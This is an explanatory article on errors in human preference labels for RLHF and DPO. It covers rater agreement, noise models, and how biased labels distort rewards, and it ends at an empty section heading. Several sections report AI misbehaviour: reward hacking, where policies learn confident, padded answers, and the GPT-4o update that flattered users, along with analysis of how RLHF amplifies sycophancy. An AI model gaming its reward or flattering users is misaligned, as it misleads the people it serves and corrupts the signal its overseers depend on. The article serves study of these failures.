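# Errors in human preference data, and how added facts and finer-grained labels improve the training signal

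## How human choices become a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Answering questions well is a different skill, and nobody has found a formula that defines a good answer. Developers therefore show people a prompt and two responses, ask which response is better, and train the model to produce more of what people pick. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, the main reason for asking people to choose is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

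The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training.

Developers have since come to rely less on RLHF where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. They can instead reward the model for passing the check. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) credits this approach with the largest gains in reasoning and tool use. Human choices, and AI imitations of them, still matter for work that no program can check, such as a research report, a travel plan or a short story.

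### One pair, from prompt to score

In an invented example, a prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened. A model already trained on example answers written by people produces two responses. One is just "1869", which is correct. The other is a well-organized paragraph about the canal that gives the date as 1859, the year digging began. The rater does not know the date, finds the paragraph more helpful, and picks it. The dataset now holds a preference pair (the prompt and its two responses) and a preference label (the record that the rater chose the paragraph).

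In practice, collection is a little more efficient than judging one pair at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

The next step turns the labels into numbers. Developers take a language model, remove its final layer, and put in a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. This is the reward model. To connect its numbers to people's choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

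$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The left-hand side is the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If the reward for $y_1$ is 1 higher, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and the absolute level of a reward has no meaning.

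Training then looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing this loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The response $y_w$ is the one the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Suppose the reward model already scores "1869" higher than the paragraph by 1. If the rater had chosen "1869", the loss would be 0.31. The rater chose the paragraph, so the loss is 1.31. This label also changes the scores more, because the size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected (73% here, compared with 27% if the rater had chosen "1869"). The larger update is sensible when the label is right, but the formula produces the same update when the rater has made a mistake.

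### From the score to a trained model

In the last stage the language model itself, now called the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

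The first part is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the policy before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and it is multiplied by $\beta$ to give the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses $0.1\times\ln 10$, or about 0.23, from its reward.

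Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model because the reward model was trained on responses from a model close to that one, and its scores are only trustworthy for similar text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that, without the penalty, the policy can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

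The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, which has become a common alternative. The objective above has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between them, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy alone:

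$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO drops the separate reward model, the sampling of new responses during training, and the reinforcement learning. It keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reference model, which still implicitly limits drift. In the Suez case, DPO makes the 1859 paragraph more likely relative to "1869". In full RLHF, a developer can give the correct date to the reward model, but under DPO the date has to reach whoever labels the pair.

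### What one label leaves out

The stored record of the Suez comparison is a single bit showing that the paragraph won. It doesn't include the rater's reason, which was the fuller explanation, or mark the date as wrong. A reward model trained on this bit could learn to give higher scores for almost any feature that distinguishes the paragraph from the other response, including its length, tone and false date.

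The label also doesn't record whether either response is true. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both can be wrong. Raters often provide more information than which response they prefer, but the training step discards it. In its early work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to binary choices for the reward model. The InstructGPT contractors marked whether outputs contained made-up facts and rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss has no term for either.

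Comparisons also lose the size of the preference. Bradley–Terry reward differences measure how reliably people choose one response over the other, so a difference of 3 isn't necessarily a bigger improvement than a difference of 1, although it looks like one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements about the same value. Most datasets hold only one comparison for each pair, so they don't measure even this reliability, and the reward model has to infer it from other pairs that look similar.

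Collecting more labels does not necessarily help. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only labels of which response is better can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Zhao and colleagues show that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best available one for some objectives, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct skills the original model can draw on. Both results are worst-case theorems, so they do not establish how often this happens with real objectives.

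### When the score rises and the answers get no better

Suppose that many raters behave like the one in the Suez example and favor the fuller answer when they cannot check the facts. The reward model learns to score length and a confident tone highly. The policy, trained against those scores, starts to answer questions about dates with three confident paragraphs. Its reward goes up, but its dates are as unreliable as before. This is reward hacking, also known as over-optimization, in which the score improves but the thing it was supposed to measure does not. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward scores well on new examples too, because the fault is in the reward model that produces the scores.

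Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this pattern in a controlled setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people for new judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized against the smaller models, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With more labels, the gold score was higher and declined less.

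Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. This is a weaker benefit than the penalty's standard justification suggests, though they warn that the result could depend heavily on their settings. Lambert still describes the penalty as the main control in practice, which is compatible with their finding because stopping in time is valuable. Over-optimization also affects DPO, even though it has no reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO-style methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

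How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons were used to learn the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put the achievable improvement at roughly $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further movement is wasted or harmful. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the maximum improvement by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than from humans.

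Reward hacking also happens in products. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the users who tried it in advance had liked it.

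### What makes a label wrong

Calling the Suez label a mistake requires a standard to compare it with. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a preference noisy when it disagrees with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. A historian would reject the label, but a majority vote might uphold it if most raters did not know the date either.

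In their experiments, the three researchers used a trusted model as the standard because it costs little to run and gives consistent judgments. However, they had trained that model on human preference pairs, so any errors in those pairs could pass into the standard. Another possible standard is what the same rater would choose with more time and the date at hand. That choice is probably closest to what the label is meant to record, but it costs the most to obtain.

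For some prompts, the expert is no help. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different AI models, and asks which is better. Two readers can disagree without either making an error.

A label can differ from the standard for three reasons. A rater may misread an answer or click the wrong button, but such random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Raters may also share a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, and collecting more labels only reinforces it. Finally, raters may have different tastes. A standard based on the majority's choices treats minority tastes as errors and shared biases as correct.

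Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the lower reward sometimes wins, which makes errors harder to count. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% went against the gold model's ranking, with no careless or biased rater involved. Measured noise rates also depend on the standard used, so a rate measured against experts and one measured against a majority of raters are different quantities, even for the same dataset.

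## Where wrong preference labels come from, and how common they are

A label can conflict with the chosen standard because of a slip, a shared bias or a difference of taste. It can also do so because the rater does not know a fact and does not look it up, like the date in the Suez example. A second rater would probably catch a misclick, but could easily not know the date either. An unclear prompt has much the same effect as a difference of taste, because two raters can reasonably read it in different ways.

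Slips are the easiest wrong labels to find, because careless raters also fail questions with an obvious answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports dropping 151 of 972 judgments of personalized chatbot answers, mostly because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other odd behavior. Careful raters also slip when the task is confusing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, reports that crowdworkers made errors when they had to provoke a model into harmful behavior and then pick its least harmful answer.

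### How often raters agree

Few preference datasets come with correct answers, so developers usually report how often two people choose the same response. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons.

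Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for their writing rather than their labeling ability, and largely left them to decide what "helpful" meant. OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat. These differences may explain part of the gap. But the Anthropic figure rests on about 320 comparisons, and the researchers suspected these were a poor sample, because their reward model also did worse on them than on the rest of the test data.

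It is tempting to read 73% agreement as 27% error, but the two are different quantities. If each of two raters independently picks the wrong response with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to an error rate of either about 16% or about 84%, because two people who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two people who are right 84% of the time. The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If the same confident paragraph misleads every rater, they all agree on the wrong label.

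*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, provides some evidence about why people disagree. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of the agreement after discussion may be deference, but it suggests that people often miss things on their own. Taking the majority choice of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. We would expect a rise of roughly this size if people made independent errors about 17% of the time, but also if nobody made mistakes and 17% of people preferred the other summary.

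Recent agreement rates are not obviously better, and they depend heavily on what raters judge. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters agreed 78.1% of the time when comparing responses from AI agents that might leak private information. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

Some disagreements between raters are mild, with one calling a tie and the other picking a winner. These made up 63% of the disagreements among five people who judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. If a form doesn't allow ties, a rater who sees no difference has to pick a winner anyway, so the label is close to random.

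Many datasets report Cohen's kappa instead of percent agreement. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. The *PrivacyAlign* raters also judged whether each response had omissions, and agreed on 75.8% of responses. They marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses, and people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, so kappa was only 0.12.

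Filtering may account for much of a high kappa. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs. They collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. With only two options, any five votes contain three that match, so this procedure would find perfect agreement even among five random votes. NVIDIA's scale has six steps, which weakens the effect, but the 0.89 still measures agreement only among the judgments they kept.

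In *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotator agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.791 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Part of the improvement came from clearer guidelines, which probably made the labels better. But NVIDIA and its contractor also discarded about half of all annotations. Dropping disagreements removes accidental errors, but it also removes pairs on which tastes differ and keeps any mistake that all the annotators make.

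### Facts that raters could have checked

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much factual errors affect people's ratings of an answer's quality. They collected 900 responses from four language models and the datasets' reference answers, for tasks that involved summarizing news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

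A separate group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's role (for example by giving opinions), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions on format or length, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting information in the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers also asked this group for overall scores and found that people who had just looked for errors gave them more weight, so it was worth keeping the groups apart.

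They then used the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, to predict the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types got a weight of zero, but each occurred in under 1% of responses, so there was little data to estimate their effects.

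The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them or don't notice them. Five people marked each of 200 pairs, and their agreement, again corrected for chance, was 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors. Finding a false statement takes more work than seeing a refusal. Unreliable marks also add random error to the explanatory variable, which tends to pull its estimated effect towards zero. So the regression probably understates how much people care about the factual errors they do notice.

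Raters also struggled to judge factual accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave it the lower score over 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as having more factual errors, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

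A second experiment tested the effect of tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Similar instructions called for simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 responses, and a third group of crowdworkers confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as a stand-in for expert labels. The table gives the percentage of responses that crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

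| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate by the crowdworkers' count but the least accurate by the researchers'. The researchers admit that their labels are not completely unbiased, but it would take a lot of bias to reverse the order.

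The crowdworkers could have looked for these errors, since their instructions told them to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for every type of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes a pair. They probably missed many of these errors for lack of time and effort rather than knowledge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

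More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Raters preferred longer answers too, up to the point where they became repetitive.

Some of NVIDIA's results, however, seem to show that raters judge substance more than style. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94. And when NVIDIA used a language model to sort raters' written reasons for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness (length was counted separately). NVIDIA's researchers credit their guidelines, which told raters to focus on substance, and they may be right. But the same people rated correctness and helpfulness, so the correlation mainly shows that people like answers they believe to be true. The written reasons can also hide the influence of style,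 because a rater who believes an answer because it sounds confident will write that it is correct.

### Disagreements that are not mistakes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the disagreements that other projects filter out. It used MultiPref, which has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and the HelpSteer2 annotations from before contested pairs were removed. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as diverging if raters chose different winners, unless every rater expressed only a slight preference or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

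The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
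| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, made-up facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors in the responses contribute to disagreement in at most a quarter of these pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and unclear prompts, and that it is a mistake to keep the majority's choice and treat the other labels as noise. If one rater prefers a 50-word answer about necklaces and another prefers a 350-word answer, neither label is wrong. Unclear prompts are also hard to avoid when raters did not write them. The InstructGPT contractors had to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors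 may have inferred it wrongly.

This is a good argument against treating disagreement as a measure of error, but it doesn't establish that errors are rare. The sample contains only pairs on which raters disagreed, so it excludes any mistake that every rater makes. The researchers also had to infer the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and they agreed moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair in which one rater was misled by padding looks much like a pair in which one rater wanted more detail. Length can be both a bias and a matter of taste, since raters tend to prefer long answers but differ on how long is too long.

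### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters sometimes change their minds when they see the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, which is about as often as two different raters agree in some of the studies above. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Not all of the changes were reversals, since participants could also switch to "about the same", and ten people is a small sample.

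Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels do not record a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people often gave almost random answers to the same political question months apart. They sort responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something.
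- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot, from whatever happens to stand out.
- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or a misreading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

The researchers tested this on two datasets in which people give scores on a scale of about 100 points instead of choosing between pairs. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model's text embeddings to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

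In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 cases were inconsistent by this rule. That figure overstates the problem, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. For PRISM, the inconsistency rate is 19.9% in the main text but 54.9% in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold on a far larger pool of pairs, so it is unclear how common the problem is there.

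PRISM also contains exact repeats, where the same person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because all 44 were already known to be inconsistent, these proportions don't apply to labels in general. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other.

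To filter the PluriHarms raters, researchers measured how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. If their inconsistency were only random noise, there would be no reason to expect this leniency.

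A problem with this measure is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will look inconsistent, while one who condemns everything on a theme will look consistent. Some of the 13-point gap may come from this, in which case filtering would remove some of the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two concrete responses is clearly better.

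Developers would have trouble screening raters for inconsistency in advance, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with a rater's state at the time, but notes that the available datasets do not reliably include rater IDs, which makes inconsistency difficult to check for afterwards too.

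### What a model's noise estimate counts

Having a program look for suspicious labels is much cheaper. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, using Cleanlab, which compares labels with a classifier's predictions and flags the ones that look wrong. Their estimated noise ratio, the share of samples flagged, was 3.6% for HelpSteer (the forerunner of HelpSteer2), 39.0% for HH-RLHF (the data behind Anthropic's early assistant) and 47.8% for SHP (drawn from online forums). It was 6.1% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

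A flag means that the classifier's prediction differs from the label, and the prediction may be wrong. A classifier that had learned nothing would flag about half of the labels in a balanced two-way set, which is close to the share flagged in SHP.

The classifier may also be given less information than the rater had. Pan and colleagues work with single responses rather than pairs, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons Anthropic describes, so they probably split each pair into one response labeled good and one labeled bad. If so, when a rater correctly picks the better of two poor answers, the classifier receives a poor answer labeled good.

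HelpSteer's 3.6% isn't comparable with the 39.0% for HH-RLHF, because HelpSteer's labels were originally scores from 0 to 4, which the researchers split into high and low for their experiments. There is also some evidence that the gap doesn't reflect a difference in quality. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter base. The HelpSteer model scored 66.1% on RewardBench, a standard test, and the HH-RLHF model scored 73.9%. The datasets differ in size and prompts, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the result would be surprising if HelpSteer had a tenth of HH-RLHF's noise.

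Systematic bias makes such estimates worse. If raters reliably favor confident falsehoods, a classifier trained on their choices will learn the same bias and flag the label as wrong when a rater chooses the true answer.

Using large language models as the standard has similar problems. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. All three leaned towards whichever response came second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time, while the people showed no such bias. Models that share a bias agree with each other more often, just as people do, so the models' 30% disagreement with people can't be taken as the human noise rate.

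### Errors that depend on the pair

Labeling mistakes are more common on some items than on others. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise, because the chance of error depends on the item's features. The simplest model of label noise instead gives every label the same chance of being wrong. In PluriHarms, scores differed by more than 30 points in 5% of cases for one pair of equivalent prompts, and in 24% for the pair about nuclear reactors, where the technical wording had changed.

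Pan and colleagues write this chance as $\rho(x)$ and show that the average training loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x)+\rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x)\big]$$

The first part rewards the model for matching the right label, and the second rewards it for matching the wrong one. With two possible labels, the second reward is larger wherever $\rho(x)$ is above one half.

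Collecting more labels per pair makes the majority label more reliable only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of getting a difficult pair wrong, the majority of three raters is wrong 35% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong 15% of the time. But if a confident false answer fools 60% of raters, adding raters increases the majority's error rate, from 65% with three raters to 85% with 25.

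An average noise rate doesn't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on pairs that most raters get wrong. Suppose raters mislabel nine pairs out of ten 10% of the time, and the tenth 70% of the time because its false answer is better written than its true one. The overall noise rate is 16%, the same as if every label had a 16% chance of being wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, a majority vote among enough raters would correct nearly every pair. In the uneven case, it would correct the nine but make the tenth more likely to be wrong. Someone would have to check the answers to find the pairs that most raters get wrong, because agreement rates can't identify them. Two raters agree 52% of the time on a pair that 40% of people mislabel, and also on one that 60% mislabel.

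## What wrong labels do to the reward and to the trained model

Suppose that 90% of raters prefer the first of two responses, and that a fifth of the labels then flip at random, as if raters sometimes clicked the wrong button. The first response can win a comparison in two ways. Either the rater prefers it and the label survives (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or the rater prefers the other response and the label flips (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). In the data, then, it wins 74% of the time. For any true preference probability $p$ and flip rate $\varepsilon$, the share of labels in its favor is

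$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. The true difference here is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, and the difference in the data is $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. The responses keep their order, but the gap between their rewards more than halves. The same thing happens in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO's best fit to data with this kind of noise is the probability in the formula, not the true one.

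Flips also squeeze large gaps more than small ones. The table shows what a 20% flip rate does to three pairs.

| Raters who prefer the better response | Labels that favor it | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

No response can win more than 80% of its comparisons at this flip rate, so no learned reward difference can exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A preference that almost everyone shares therefore looks only a little stronger than one that nine in ten people share. Changing $\beta$ cannot restore the relative sizes of the gaps, because the best policy depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ would compensate only if all gaps had shrunk by the same factor.

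### What the order needs to survive

The calculation assumes enough data to measure the 74% accurately. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives an idea of how much is enough. For a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, and for a simplified class of models, it bounds the error by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of preference pairs. Keeping this bound constant takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a 20% flip rate as with clean labels, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

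The flip rate also has to be the same for every pair. Suppose raters compare responses A and B only with a third response, C. A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, so A should get the higher reward (2.20 above C, compared with 1.39 for B). If a fifth of the labels flip on both pairs, their leads over C fall to 1.05 and 0.75, and A stays ahead. But if the flips affect only A's pair, A's lead falls to 1.05 while B's stays at 1.39, and the reward model ranks B above A even though neither pair's flip rate exceeds 20%. This could easily happen if raters misjudged A more often because it was correct but dull.

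Finally, the error rate has to be below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favor the worse option more often than the better one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the task's own reward 60% of the time in one dataset of a robotic hand handling a pen, and 55% in another. The raters may have been judging something that the reward formula doesn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked, but for a developer who wants to maximize that formula, their labels are still worse than random ones.

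### When most raters pick the false answer

Random flips at a rate below one half move every preference towards 50% but never past it, whereas a bias that raters share can push a preference past 50%. Majority voting then strengthens the error. In the earlier example, a confident false answer fools 60% of raters. If a developer collects many such pairs and stores the majority's choice as each label, the lead that the reward model learns for the false answer grows with the number of raters per pair.

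| Raters per pair | Labels that favor the false answer | Learned reward lead of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.71 |

If only 40% of raters had preferred the false answer, the same numbers would apply to the true answer's lead. The stored labels look more consistent as the number of raters rises, which a developer would normally take as a sign of better data.

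Training the policy then enlarges the bias again. Suppose the starting model gives the false answer 30% of the time and the true one 70% of the time. If raters split 60–40 in favor of the false answer, with only one rater per pair, the false answer gets a reward lead of 0.41. The best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, this lead multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 58. The trained model then gives the false answer 96% of the time.

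Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out in general for models that agree with users' false beliefs. In the notation used here, the share of responses that show the behavior changes by

$$\frac{s\,(1-s)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $s$ is the share in the starting model, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with and without the behavior, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few agreeable responses with very high rewards can dominate $m_1$. A reward model may therefore prefer corrections on average and still make the policy more agreeable under strong optimization.

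Because of the factor $s(1-s)$, agreement increases only slightly if the model almost never endorses the false belief to begin with. In the example above, a starting rate of 0.01% would rise only to about 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues also found in experiments that reward gaps in favor of agreement are common, and that optimization shifted the policy's behavior in every configuration they tried.

### Training on a known amount of noise

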